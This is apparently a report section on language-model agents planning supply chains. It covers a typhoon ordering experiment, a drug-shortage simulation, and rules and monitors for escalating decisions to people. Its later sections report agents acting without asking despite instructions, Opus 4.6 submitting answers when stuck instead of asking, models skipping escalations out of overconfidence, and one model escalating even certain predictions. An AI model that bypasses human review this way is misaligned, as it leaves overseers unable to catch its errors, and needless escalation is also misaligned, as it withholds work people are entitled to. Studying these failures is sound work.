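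When all four firms held a buffer, none of the buffers Joo and colleagues tried lowered costs. At the full size, the warning raised costs by 62.8. The retailer and wholesaler had drawn stock away from the importer, the firm right behind the port, before the closure, so the importer ran short sooner. In the storms that closed the port as the update predicted, the retailer's backlog fell by more than a third, but the importer's rose by more than a third, and the whole chain's costs were 77.6 higher than with no warning.

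These results held under eight changes to the setting, including a shorter closure, a more accurate update and a doubled backlog cost. The importer's best buffer was always a quarter or half of the expected shortage.

### What the four models ordered

Joo and colleagues then replaced the rules with language-model agents. They tested GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol from OpenAI, and Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 from Anthropic. The same model ran all four firms in a chain, with a separate agent for each firm. Each agent saw its own firm's figures and every warning, but not the other firms' stock, and was instructed to minimize the total cost of all four firms. They ran each model on ten of the 1,000 demand paths, with and without the warning.

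| Model | Extra stock ordered (full buffer = 1) | Change in expected cost | Paths with higher cost | p-value | Share of loss from false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.89 | +17.0 | 5 of 10 | 0.56 | 83% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.84 | +26.3 | 7 of 10 | 0.19 | 90% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.34 | +61.9 | 10 of 10 | 0.002 | 47% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 2.36 | +169.4 | 10 of 10 | 0.002 | 44% |

The second column covers days 11 to 15 when the update pointed toward the port. It shows the chain's extra orders divided by the 14.0 extra units that the rule with the full buffer ordered.

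By this measure, Terra's response was about right and the other three models over-reacted. But the rule with half the buffer cost less and ordered only 7.0 extra units. Even Terra ordered 1.8 times that amount, and Opus ordered 6.7 times. Terra's importer came close to the best response, ordering 4.0 extra units against 8.0 for the importer with the full buffer. More than half of Terra's extra orders came from the factory.

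The other three models also stocked up at the retailer and the wholesaler, which the port does not supply directly. In the Opus chain, these two firms ordered a combined 15.7 extra units. Every agent's instructions included the port's location and the goal of minimizing cost across the whole chain.

The damage came from four firms each ordering a little extra every day in response to the same message, and no single order had to look strange. On day 11, a Sonnet retailer explained that the possible closure justified "a small buffer". The Opus chain ordered 46.8 extra units across four firms and five days, an average of 2.3 per order, when daily consumer demand could be anywhere from 0 to 8 units. A cap on order size would probably not have blocked these orders, and a manager checking them one at a time would have had little reason to object.

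Testing the models for the bullwhip effect in normal weather would also have missed the problem. In those conditions, average order swings at all four firms were smaller than the swings in consumer demand, whichever model ran the supply chain.

The agents in all four chains used the update, ordering more on average when the storm was heading for the port than when it was turning away. But most of the extra stock was already on order before the update arrived. Opus, for example, had ordered 37.3 extra units in the previous four days, and firms could not cancel their orders. When the storm turned away, the rule with the full buffer ordered 1.9 units less than normal to reduce its surplus, but Sol, Opus and Sonnet kept ordering more than normal. In the 12 days after the authority announced that the port would stay open, the language-model chains carried 1.3 to 3.8 times as much surplus stock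 as the rule did.

### What the warning cost

Costs were higher with the warning by about 3% for Terra, 4% for Sol, 7% for Opus and 16% for Sonnet, relative to each chain's expected cost without a warning. The increases for Terra and Sol could easily be chance. For both Opus and Sonnet, the warning raised costs on all ten demand paths. If the warning had no effect and each path were equally likely to go either way, all ten would move in the same direction only 2 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 0.2% of the time, which is the smallest p-value this test can give with ten paths.

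Comparing the models with the best rule is a stricter test, because a planner could have used the warning to save money. That rule, which held half the buffer, gained 7.8 on the same ten paths. Sol, Opus and Sonnet did significantly worse, even after correcting for four comparisons. Terra also did worse, but not significantly.

Joo and colleagues also calculated a "panic ratio", which divides a chain's loss from the warning by the typhoon's average cost to an order-up-to chain that receives no warning. The ratio is 6.15 for Sonnet and 2.25 for Opus on these ten paths, where the typhoon happened to do little damage. Using the typhoon's average cost over all 1,000 paths lowers the ratios to 2.93 and 1.07. Sonnet's reaction cost much more than the typhoon on either basis, but Opus's may have cost about the same.

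This is partly because Opus and Sonnet already held a lot of stock, which is the main reason their chains cost 44% and 77% more than the order-up-to chain in normal weather. Because of that stock, a closure without warning added only about 15 to the cost of either chain, compared with 55 for the order-up-to chain. Opus and Sonnet therefore had less reason to buy more when a warning came, but they reacted at least as strongly as the models that held less stock.

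### Why Sonnet lost the most

Opus ordered more extra stock than Sonnet but lost just over a third as much, so the amount ordered cannot fully explain the losses. Joo and colleagues checked this by setting the buffers of order-up-to chains so that their total extra orders matched each model's. The chains matched to Opus lost between 42 and 73, a range that includes Opus's loss of 61.9. Those matched to Sonnet lost only 23 to 37, while Sonnet lost 169.4.

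Sonnet placed most of its extra orders too late. In the storms where the update pointed toward the port, Terra placed 51% of its extra orders on days 11 and 12, when the importer's purchases could still get through, compared with 45% for Sol, 38% for Opus and 27% for Sonnet. After the authority announced the closure, Sonnet ordered 30.8 units more than it did in the same closure without a warning, while Terra, Sol and Opus ordered less because they had already stocked up.

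Those late orders could not help the importer, because the port released nothing for three days and then at most 5 units a day, however much the importer had ordered. Sonnet's wholesaler also ordered more than it would have without a warning, which drained the importer's stock. The importer's backlog tripled from 63.7 to 191.3 unit-days (one unit-day is one unit owed for one day). When the closure came as the update predicted, the warning raised the Sonnet chain's cost by 204.0, of which the increase in this backlog accounted for 127.6. Opus, Sol and Terra lost money by holding too much stock, while Sonnet's losses came mostly from a shortage that its own orders had made worse.

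Sonnet also gave little weight to goods already on order. Joo and colleagues measured this with a regression, which estimates how an agent's order changes with each of its inputs. At the importer, each extra unit in stock lowered Opus's next order by 0.25 units, and each extra unit on order lowered it by 0.21, so Opus gave goods on order 84% of the weight it gave goods in stock. Across the four firms, this figure was 69% to 90% for Terra, 52% to 84% for Opus and 47% to 80% for Sol. For Sonnet, it was 27% at the importer and 13% at the wholesaler, below the 34% that Sterman found for human players of the Beer Game. At the retailer and the factory, Sonnet ordered more when it already had more goods on order.

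Every agent's instructions included the supply-line figure, so Sonnet had the information but used it poorly. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) also reports that language-model agents order short-sightedly in the Beer Game and that this adds to the bullwhip effect.

Still, four models are too few to establish that undercounting caused the loss. Opus counted about as much of its supply line as Sol did but lost more than twice as much. Joo and colleagues suggest a direct test, showing each agent its inventory position with the supply line included, but did not run it. Their simulation may also exaggerate Sonnet's shortage, because the simulated port handles only this chain's cargo, so the importer's extra orders lengthen its own queue. One importer's orders would hardly affect the queue at a port like Shanghai, unless many other importers were using similar agents.

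### False alarms

A false alarm here is a warning followed by no closure. It does not mean that the forecaster made a mistake, because a port with a 50% chance of closing should stay open half the time.

False alarms caused 83% of Terra's loss and 90% of Sol's. When the port did close, the extra stock saved almost as much in backlog costs as it added in holding costs. After an update pointing toward the port, for example, it added 54.8 to Sol's holding costs in a closure and cut its backlog costs by 49.2. A firm that tested Sol only on closures would have concluded that Sol's response to warnings was almost harmless. For Opus and Sonnet, false alarms caused slightly less than half the loss, so testing them only on closures would have revealed a problem but understated it.

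False alarms are also easy to excuse afterwards. If the port stays open, the surplus stock looks like unused insurance, and a manager may well approve of it. A firm can tell whether it bought too much stock only by averaging over many storms, and it may face one or two a year.

A possible remedy is to show the warning only to the importer, since a buffer at any other firm was not worthwhile. Joo and colleagues gave the warning to all four firms in every run, so they did not test this. Restricting the warning would be hard in practice, because typhoon forecasts are public and an agent that reads the news would find them.

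People also tend to order too much ahead of an expected jump in demand, as *Bracing for demand shocks* (2014) found in three sets of experiments. Participants found uncertainty about the timing of the jump harder to handle than uncertainty about its size, and more information about both reduced the error. The typhoon agents had fairly precise information about timing, but three of the four models still ordered too much. People can over-order by much more even without a warning. In an article for MIT Sloan, Sterman describes a version of the Beer Game in which demand was constant and players knew it in advance, yet 22% of them placed orders more than 25 times as large as demand.

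Language models do not always overreact to storms. In CyPortQA, a benchmark in which models read hurricane forecasts and choose an alert level for a port, they often set the level too low. Joo and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the task. A model in CyPortQA gives a single answer, but an ordering agent decides again every day and can order a little extra each time.

### Early alerts in a simulated drug market

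*ShortageSim* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with warnings about medicines. Language models play the drug manufacturers, a group of hospitals that buys from them, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can issue public alerts but cannot order anyone to produce more. Each round represents three months. In some rounds a manufacturer loses part of its capacity, and the hospital group cannot see how much or for how long.

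Cui and colleagues compared two policies on 40 simulated shortages. When the FDA agent issued alerts only after confirming a shortage, the buyer stockpiled an average of 7.7%. When it warned of possible shortages in advance, stockpiling rose to 16.9%, increasing competition for medicine, while total supply stayed about the same. The manufacturers did not invest in more capacity because they were unsure whether the demand would last.

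The buyer had a stronger incentive to stockpile than the typhoon agents did. The penalty for each unit that patients needed but did not get was eleven times the cost of holding a spare unit for a round, whereas in the typhoon game a late unit costs only twice as much per day as a spare one. The buyer's instructions also said to stockpile only when there were credible signs of a shortage, such as FDA alerts, which comes close to telling the model to stockpile when it receives one. Cui and colleagues did not calculate the best amount to hold, so their result shows that the alerts increased stockpiling but not that 16.9% was too much.

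Real hospitals do stockpile. UChicago Medicine's *Drug shortages* describes a survey in which more than 80% of pharmacists reported hoarding medicines in response to shortages. The survey does not show whether an earlier warning would have led to more hoarding.

Simulated shortages lasted longer when the regulator kept quiet. In a separate test on 11 cases where a manufacturer had stopped production, Cui and colleagues removed the FDA's announcements. The simulated shortages lasted 19.1% longer than the real ones, compared with 4.5% longer when the FDA could make announcements. Without them, the buyer kept stockpiling because deliveries were falling short, and manufacturers were more reluctant to expand. The simulation was less accurate in the 40 cases used to compare early and late alerts, where shortages ended about a third sooner than in reality. The study used models from 2024 and 2025,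 so its exact percentages are a poor guide to how newer ones would behave.

### How far the typhoon results can be trusted

Ten demand paths are enough to detect a large loss but not a small gain, so a model that responded perfectly to the warning might have looked no different from one that ignored it. With ten paths, the best rule's gain of 7.8 had a 95% confidence interval from −6.9 to 26.6, and it took 1,000 paths to show that the benefit was real. For Terra, the interval ran from a saving of 9.0 to a loss of 47.2.

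The agents can answer the same prompt differently, which adds to the uncertainty. Joo and colleagues reused an agent's answer whenever it faced exactly the same prompt, which kept the runs with and without a warning identical until day 11. From then on, the agent answered separately in each run, and only once, so some of the difference between the runs is due to chance. Amar's repeated games with GPT-6 Luna showed that such differences can be large enough to reverse a conclusion about a disruption. Chance probably does not explain the losses of Opus and Sonnet, which occurred on every path, but it could explain much of the difference between Terra and Sol.

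The models also had little opportunity to calculate. Joo and colleagues set the reasoning effort to low, and the instructions asked for an order and one short sentence, with no working. Opus averaged 146 tokens of reasoning per reply (a token is a short piece of text, often a word) and Terra 51. Working out a buffer takes one line of arithmetic, and the same models might have found it with more time to reason. All the runs used the same wording of the instructions, which a firm could easily improve, for example by stating the formula for the expected shortage. The results therefore apply to these models in a cheap, fast configuration. A firm ordering thousands of products a day might well choose that configuration, but it could use a different one during a typhoon.

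No people played the typhoon game. The "human-like" rule that Joo, Cheon and Lee used for comparison bases its ordinary orders on how Sterman's players ordered, but it adjusts for the warning with the same buffer formula as the order-up-to rule. Its gain of 6.3 on the ten paths does not show that real buyers would have gained anything, and the experiments on demand shocks suggest that they might have over-ordered too.

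### A rare event of a known kind

The typhoon required only recalculation, according to the improvisation test used for the earlier disruptions. The warning gave the probability, date and likely length of a closure, and the agents chose only how much to order. The models had also probably read about typhoons many times. The experiment shows that recalculation can go wrong even under these favorable conditions, but it does not test how the same agents would handle a wholly new situation.

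Firms had much less information in the disruptions of 2000 and 2026 than the typhoon agents had. Philips gave Nokia and Ericsson an incorrect estimate of a one-week delay, and nobody could have given shipping companies a reliable probability that the Strait of Hormuz would close, or a date for its reopening. An agent in that position has to estimate the risk before it can decide how much to order. It could overreact, as most of the typhoon agents did, or fail to react because no notice included a probability.

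The four-day lead time also made the typhoon warning more useful than such a warning would often be. With a lead time of three weeks, no order placed after the warning could arrive before the closure. The importer would have to divert goods already at sea to another port, pay for air freight or ask its customers to wait, and the agents in this experiment had none of these options.

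## When an agent should hand a decision to a person

None of the agents in the typhoon game could ask a person for help. A person checking every order would have had to read 160 orders in 40 days, all for one product. A firm that lets agents plan therefore needs a rule for which decisions people should see.

### The cost rule

A planner should escalate a decision when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the planner is wrong, L is the loss a person would avoid in that case, and c is the cost of the review, including any harm from the delay. If a person could avoid a loss of $400,000 and the review costs $8,000, the threshold is 8,000/400,000 = 2%. The planner should act alone only if it is at least 98% likely to be right.

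*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves a version of this rule for a planner that knows its true chance of being right. Its model assumes the person is always right, so a review removes the whole cost of an error. In a disruption, a person can often prevent only part of that cost. If a port closure will cost a firm $1 million whatever anyone does, and a better plan would avoid a further $400,000 loss, only the $400,000 counts toward L. If the person would find the better plan only half the time, L falls to $200,000 and the threshold rises to 4%.

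Review also costs more in a crisis, when everybody needs the same few experts. If reviewing one decision means neglecting another review worth $40,000, the total cost is $48,000 and the threshold is 12%.

The chance of error is the hardest of the three to estimate. In ordinary conditions, a firm can use the planner's record. A planner that got 50 of 10,000 similar decisions wrong has an error rate of about 0.5%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%, a firm needs about 150 similar decisions without an error. In new conditions, it has no similar decisions to count, and the record from calm years is little help. Gieger and Metzger suggest that people should validate an agent's proposals at first and that its autonomy should grow with its accuracy. That is reasonable for routine work, but an agent given autonomy after two quiet years could still have it when a war disrupts supply.

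When the stakes are high, a rough estimate of the chance of error is often enough. If the threshold for escalating is 2%, the planner should escalate whether that chance is 10% or 40%. Precision matters more for decisions with moderate stakes, such as an order where a mistake costs $100 and a review costs $20.

Overconfidence leads a planner to skip reviews it should request. Suppose it overstates its chance of being right by five percentage points. With a threshold of 98%, it will act alone when its true chance is only 93%. It then saves the $8,000 cost of a review but takes on an expected avoidable loss of 7% of $400,000, or $28,000.

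### What can trigger an escalation

Because nobody can measure the chance of error directly in new conditions, firms have to rely on signs that it has risen.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative forecast error | Demand that moves away from the forecast and stays there | Problems with supply |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Figures far outside past data, such as tripled demand | A network that works differently while its figures look normal |
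| Overdue shipments and stock mismatches | Lost, late or miscounted goods | Goods lost long before they are due |
| Disagreement between planners | Mistakes that only one planner makes | Mistakes that both make, such as trusting a false record |
| Size or irreversibility of the action | Large mistakes, whatever their cause | Small repeated mistakes, and failures to act |
| The agent's own stated doubt | Gaps that the agent has recognized | Confident mistakes |

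The usual tool for monitoring cumulative forecast error is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. Take each period's error (demand minus forecast) and divide it by the normal standard deviation of the errors to get Z_t. Then keep two running totals, one for each direction:

U_t = max(0, U_(t−1) + Z_t − k)

D_t = min(0, D_(t−1) + Z_t + k)

The chart gives an alarm when the total U_t rises above h or the total D_t falls below −h. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that the constant k pulls both totals back toward zero in ordinary conditions and works best at half the size of the shift the user wants to detect. Standard settings are k = 0.5 and h = 5.

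*CUSUM ARL*, a guide from the statistics software vendor SigmaXL, gives an average of 10.38 periods for these settings to detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation. When both charts have a false alarm every 370 periods, a CUSUM detects the same shift in about 10 periods, while a chart that considers only the latest period needs about 44. A CUSUM detects large jumps immediately. In the earlier panic-buying example, demand rose from 100 to 300. If errors normally had a standard deviation of 25 units, the first error would be eight standard deviations, and the CUSUM would give an alarm in the first week, even though the errors averaged zero over the whole episode.

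A lost shipment never triggers a monitor of true demand, because it doesn't change what customers want. In the shop that lost 12 units in a truck fire, demand and the forecast were both 4 units a day. Every error was zero, so U_t = max(0, 0 + 0 − 0.5) = 0 and D_t = min(0, 0 + 0 + 0.5) = 0 every day, even though half the customers left with nothing.

A shop that records only its sales might get a misleading alarm. If the standard deviation is one unit, two days without sales take D_t to −3.5 and then −7, which is past the limit. The alarm suggests that demand has fallen, and the natural response is to order less.

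A check for overdue shipments would have revealed the loss on the first morning, when 4 units failed to arrive. This check is much less useful when lead times are long, as with the refinery whose tanker stopped communicating 12 days before it was due. Counting the stock on the shelf is also a good way to check the records, but it can't cover goods still at sea.

When a planner has many inputs, checks for unfamiliar ones need careful limits to avoid too many false alarms. Alibaba's DeepStock uses about 190 figures to describe each product and its market. If each figure had a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling outside its past range on an ordinary day, and the figures were independent, about 17% of products would trigger a false alarm. Checking each figure separately can also miss the dangerous case, which may be a rare combination of ordinary values, like those that led Amazon's trained networks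 to place odd orders.

Running a simple rule alongside the main planner can expose that kind of mistake. When an Amazon network kept buying a product it already had far too much of, an order-up-to rule would have ordered nothing. But this check would miss a lost shipment, because both planners would count it as stock and agree on the wrong order. Asking one language model the same question many times is an even weaker check, as the votes in the Beer Game showed.

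A firm can set limits on an action's size or irreversibility without estimating the chance of error. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines these limits with a confidence threshold, so that an agent escalates if its chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds its spending limit. It lists purchases as irreversible, so the rule, taken literally, would send every order from a replenishment planner to a person. The irreversibility rule works better if a firm reserves it for commitments that are both large and hard to undo, such as a year's contract with a new supplier.

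These limits also miss decisions to do nothing. An order of zero is never large, and the agent can always order later, but waiting was Ericsson's costliest decision after the Philips fire. The limits also miss damage that builds up slowly, as it did when the typhoon agents placed many small extra orders.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a planner's past errors to put a range around its next forecast. If a planner has made 99 forecasts, the firm ranks their errors from smallest to largest, ignoring direction. For a 90% range, it uses the 90th error, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that error is 30 units, a forecast of 100 units becomes a range of 70 to 130. The firm can hand the decision to a person whenever the right order for 70 units would be very different from the right order for 130.

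The method works with any forecasting model, even a poor one, because the guarantee comes from how the errors rank. If the next error comes from the same conditions as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among them, so it has a 90% chance of ranking in the first 90. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability. It fails when conditions suddenly change, because the next error will then nearly always rank last. In the panic-buying example, the first four errors were 200, 160, 128 and 102 units, all outside a range of plus or minus 30.

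Adaptive versions widen the range after each miss. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, update the miss rate that the method aims for:

a_(t+1) = a_t + γ(α − miss_t)

Here α is the miss rate the user wants, miss_t is 1 if demand fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast a_t adjusts. With α = 10% and γ = 0.05, every miss lowers a_t by 4.5 percentage points and every success raises it by 0.5 points.

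Suppose the planner keeps using the same 99 past errors, the largest of which was 60. Three misses in a row lower a_t from 10% to 5.5%, then 1%, then −3.5%. Once a_t is below zero, the range covers every possible level of demand, and it stays that way for at least seven weeks. That is a good reason to call a person, but here it comes three weeks into the surge, and the CUSUM had already given an alarm in the first week.

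The adaptive version restores the promised miss rate only as a long-run average. It assumes nothing about how demand behaves, but with these settings it guarantees only that the share of misses over T periods will be within 19/T of the target. It takes 380 periods, or more than seven years of weekly forecasts, to guarantee a share within five percentage points of the target, so the guarantee is almost no use to a firm in any particular month of a crisis. Like the CUSUM, a range for demand also doesn't account for whether goods will arrive.

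### Two thousand false alarms a day

A two-sided CUSUM with standard settings gives a false alarm about every 465 periods, according to SigmaXL, or about every 15 months for one product checked daily. A firm that monitored a million items this way, roughly the number that DeepStock handles, would get about 2,150 false alarms a day. Reviewing them at five minutes each would occupy 22 people full time.

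Real data can cause many more false alarms, because the calculation assumes that errors follow a bell curve and are independent from day to day. SigmaXL found that a strongly skewed distribution, which is common for products that sell slowly, increased false alarms by a factor of 2.3. Bourazas shows that for a one-sided chart with different settings, the average interval between false alarms fell from 200 periods to 38 when each error included half of the previous one. A forecast that lags behind demand produces errors like these. Bourazas's remedy is to model this pattern and monitor only what is left over.

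Raising the limit h helps more than one might expect. Bourazas gives an approximation for the average interval between false alarms on one side of the chart:

interval ≈ (e^(2kb) − 2kb − 1) / (2k²), with b = h + 1.166

Monitoring for shifts in both directions halves the average time between false alarms. Doubling the threshold h from 5 to 10 lengthens that time from about 470 periods to about 70,000, so a million items checked daily would produce around 14 false alarms a day. The average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation only doubles, from about 10 periods to 20. With daily checks, that is a long wait if the stock will last ten days. The approximation is also probably too optimistic for skewed data, where extreme errors are more common.

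A firm can also use the cost rule to rank alarms. Suppose that each day 100 items have real problems that set off alarms, and there are 2,150 false alarms. About 4% of the alarms are real, so a review that costs $10 is worthwhile only if catching a real problem would save more than $225. The firm can safely ignore many alarms about cheap, slow-selling products, as long as the problems are unrelated.

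Alarms on different items often have the same cause. A closed factory affects many products from one supplier at once, while false alarms are scattered across the catalog. Suppose a firm stocks a million items, 400 from each of 2,500 suppliers, and each item gives a false alarm about once every 465 days. A supplier's items will then give an average of 400/465 = 0.86 false alarms a day. If false alarms are independent, eight or more from one supplier on the same day will happen by chance about once every four months across the whole firm. Eight alarms together therefore justify a phone call to the supplier, even if none of them would justify a review alone. A person can ask whether the factory is running and apply the answer to all 400 items.

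Grouping alarms requires knowing what the products have in common, which could be a supplier, a ship, a port or a chip inside products from several unrelated suppliers. AlMahri and colleagues cite research finding that more than a third of disruptions start beyond a firm's direct suppliers, where most firms have little information. Their own system starts with a news report and identifies the suppliers affected by the event. Combining this with grouping would be useful, because a cluster of alarms that matches a reported fire is much stronger evidence than either alone. But grouping can't help with an isolated failure, such as one lost truck carrying one product. It can also produce false clusters during a holiday or a promotion, when demand for many products moves together for harmless reasons.

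### How long the decision can wait

Time-to-survive is how long a firm can keep serving its customers after it loses a site, using the stock and capacity that remain. It sets the deadline for an escalation:

latest time to escalate = time-to-survive − time to carry out the response − time to decide

Suppose a firm loses a factory and has enough parts and finished goods for 21 days. Another supplier would need 14 days to deliver, and managers need two days to choose one, so the planning agent has to escalate to them within five days. It can gather evidence until then, but it shouldn't wait any longer to become more certain.

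Sometimes the deadline for ordering a replacement passes before anything goes wrong. The refinery whose tanker went silent had enough crude for 15 days, but a replacement took 20 days to arrive, so it would have come too late however quickly the planner escalated. The firm needed either a larger stock, bought beforehand, or a faster remedy, such as borrowing crude from a neighbor.

A firm can work out this deadline without knowing how long the disruption will last. After the Philips fire, a deadline based on Ericsson's own stock would have required a decision within the week, whether or not its managers believed Philips's estimate. But the calculation depends on accurate records. After the truck fire, the shop had enough stock for five days of sales according to its books, but really had enough for only two. Firms should count only goods whose location somebody has recently confirmed.

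The planner also needs a way to act while it waits for a person's decision. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes agents that pause, notify a person and resume after approval. Pausing is harmless for an agent drafting a report, but a replenishment planner that stops ordering for two days creates a two-day gap in deliveries one lead time later.

It is often better to keep ordering the usual amount as a holding action and ignore the suspect records. If the shop had ordered 4 units every evening after the fire, it would have lost sales only on days two and three. From day four on, 4 units would have arrived each morning, enough for every customer, whereas the shop never recovered under the order-up-to rule. If the missing goods had merely been late, steady ordering would have left the shop with 8 extra units, or two days of sales, which is a small mistake. Steady ordering is a bad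 choice when demand has changed, so the best holding action depends on which alarm went off.

For larger commitments, the planner can look for steps that keep options open, such as reserving a supplier's capacity with a right to cancel. The message to the manager should include the deadline and what the planner will do if nobody replies. If nobody has replied as the deadline approaches, the planner should contact the next person on a list and, if that also fails, carry out a fallback that managers approved in advance. In one account of the Philips fire, the news stayed with a technician at Ericsson for weeks, and a deadline like this would have sent it to someone else.

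Gieger and Metzger argue that the faster agents can act, the more precisely firms need to set thresholds and escalation paths before a disruption. *Agentic AI for Supply Chain Resilience* (Pogna, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from interviews and two focus groups, in which practitioners listed actions an agent may always take and actions it may never take. The advice is sensible but rests on expert opinion, and neither source measures whether firms with such lists handle disruptions better.

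### Whether agents stop and ask

A planner that recognized its own limits would make many of the other triggers unnecessary. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the best policy for an agent that keeps updating its estimate of whether it will succeed. The agent should hand over the task when that estimate falls below a threshold that changes as the work proceeds. In a first test, a small coding model that could hand over partway through an answer did better at equal cost than a system that checked finished answers. But the model handed its work to a larger model rather than a person, and the policy depends on how accurate the agent's estimate is.

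Those estimates are often poor. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models predictions to make, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and then asked each model whether to act on its prediction or escalate. They told the models how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases, and found the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. This threshold ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B, so Llama would usually have escalated even a prediction that was certain to be right. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious. In the example with $400,000 at stake, the right threshold is 98%, so GPT-5-mini's default would be far too low.

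When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju withheld the accuracy figure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Telling GPT-5-mini that an error cost four times as much as a review, and giving it more time to reason, raised its share of correct escalation decisions from 65% to 87%. Training a small Qwen model to work through the cost rule step by step raised its share to almost 100%, including on a kind of task it had not trained on. But without the accuracy figure, that model made up an estimate, typically 75–85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. At the four-to-one cost ratio, it was right only 48–68% of the time. A supply chain agent in an unprecedented disruption would also have a sound rule but no reliable accuracy figure to use in it.

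In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask for missing information. They removed or obscured three to five essential facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks, and agents could ask a simulated person for them. Four leading models solved 86–91% of the database tasks within three attempts when given all the facts, but 5–39% when they had to ask. On the programming tasks, the figures fell from 67–85% to 1–9%.

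The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps in the database tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 59% of them, but almost two-thirds of its questions were irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.6 often recognized that it was stuck but submitted an answer instead of asking. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, rewarding useful questions and penalizing useless ones. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with programming.

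Agents sometimes act without asking even when their instructions tell them to ask. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on office requests, some of them ambiguous, such as a request to forward an email when two messages fit the description. The models acted without asking first in 38.8% of the ambiguous cases, with rates from 20% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62% for DeepSeek V3.2. The rate was 11% when the item stood alone and 76% when it belonged to a series or a thread. Supply chain records are nearly always linked in this way, since an order belongs to a contract, a shipment and a production plan.

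Newer models have improved unevenly. *NFTBench* (November 2026) tests agents on tasks with digital collectibles. Ten of its 15 models solved at most 30% of the invented tasks that required a clarifying question, while 12 of the 15 solved more than 70% of the invented tasks they could carry out without asking. Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash each completed 194 of 213 tasks overall, but Opus succeeded on 11 of the 13 that required a question and DeepSeek on only 6. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise comparison, but they show how a high overall success rate can hide an agent's failure to ask when it needs to.

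None of these studies involved a supply chain. The closest is *CyPortQA* (Kuai, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which gave seven models the forecasts for real storms and asked which US Coast Guard alert level a port should adopt. The models chose the right level 10–35% of the time, and all seven set it too low more often than too high. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for example, set it too low in 58% of cases and too high in 22%. For some models, the published rates add up to much less than 100%, so the exact figures need caution. All seven models are also now old. If the alert level determines when people get involved, setting it too low means they hear about the storm late.

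The same models were much better at reading the forecasts. The best of them correctly answered more than 80% of true-or-false questions, such as whether a port lay in a storm's path. The Coast Guard instead uses fixed wind-speed thresholds to trigger a preliminary alert level, and officials then decide the final level with the port authorities. This brings people in without requiring a model to judge that the storm is serious.

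### What people do with the decisions they receive

Handing a decision to a person helps only if people improve on the planner, and field studies show that they often don't. *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply chain companies whose staff could adjust the software's forecasts. In three of the companies, the adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy most, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that the staff were too optimistic about sales.

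Perhaps people make large changes when they know something the software doesn't, such as a customer's plans, and small ones because they feel they ought to do something. The study can't confirm this explanation, because staff chose which forecasts to adjust. It also measured accuracy rather than cost, and covered ordinary trading.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) avoids the problem of self-selection by testing overrides experimentally at a retailer of replacement car parts. Letting merchants override the software reduced profitability by almost 6%. But overrides increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing, perhaps because the software had little sales history to learn from. Past data is a similarly poor guide during a disruption.

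These results are less favorable to human review than those of the classroom experiment with InventoryBench, in which each player managed one product at a time. Buyers with thousands of products can give each one far less attention, and a request to approve an order for 141 units prompts the small, uninformed changes that did harm in the study by Fildes and colleagues. A planner would do better to ask for a fact it lacks, such as whether a particular ship has left port, and then recalculate the order itself.

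## How to test the handover before it is needed

A firm that sets escalation thresholds is guessing how its planner and its staff will behave in a disruption. It can test some of those guesses beforehand in a simulation, most obviously by replaying a past disruption and checking whether the planner escalates in time.

### Why a replay is a weak test

Suppose a tester gives a language model Ericsson's records from March 2000, including Philips's estimate of a one-week delay, and the model escalates immediately. It may have inferred from the records that the estimate was doubtful, or its training data may have included what happened to Ericsson. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) warns that a model's predictions about past events mix reasoning with recall, and that the two look the same in the results.

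Telling the model to ignore what it knows helps only partly. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. The models predicted events from before the end of their training much better than later ones, and the instruction closed only 48% of that gap overall and 33% for politics and geopolitics. Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed the problem, since about 98% of it mentioned nothing from after the January 2023 cutoff.

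A comparison of two models makes it unlikely that the later events were simply harder to predict. On questions about the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, made much smaller errors than GPT-5.1, whose data stopped in September. The two models did about equally well on events that happened after both sets of training data ended.

*Agentic Trading* (2026) describes tests that hide names and dates from the model. Hiding them may work for an obscure supplier's bankruptcy, but it would hardly work for a disruption in the Strait of Hormuz, which a model would recognize from a description.

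Testers can also limit tests to events that happened after the model's training. That removes the problem but leaves few cases, and the next model's training data will include those too. *FinCosmos* (2026) cites evidence that a model's knowledge can stop months before the date its developer gives, so the usable period may start a little before that date.

A replay is an unreliable test of a network trained on the replayed weeks, so developers can hold those weeks out of the training data. But no replay can show what would have happened after a handover that nobody made, because the records contain only the decisions people made at the time.

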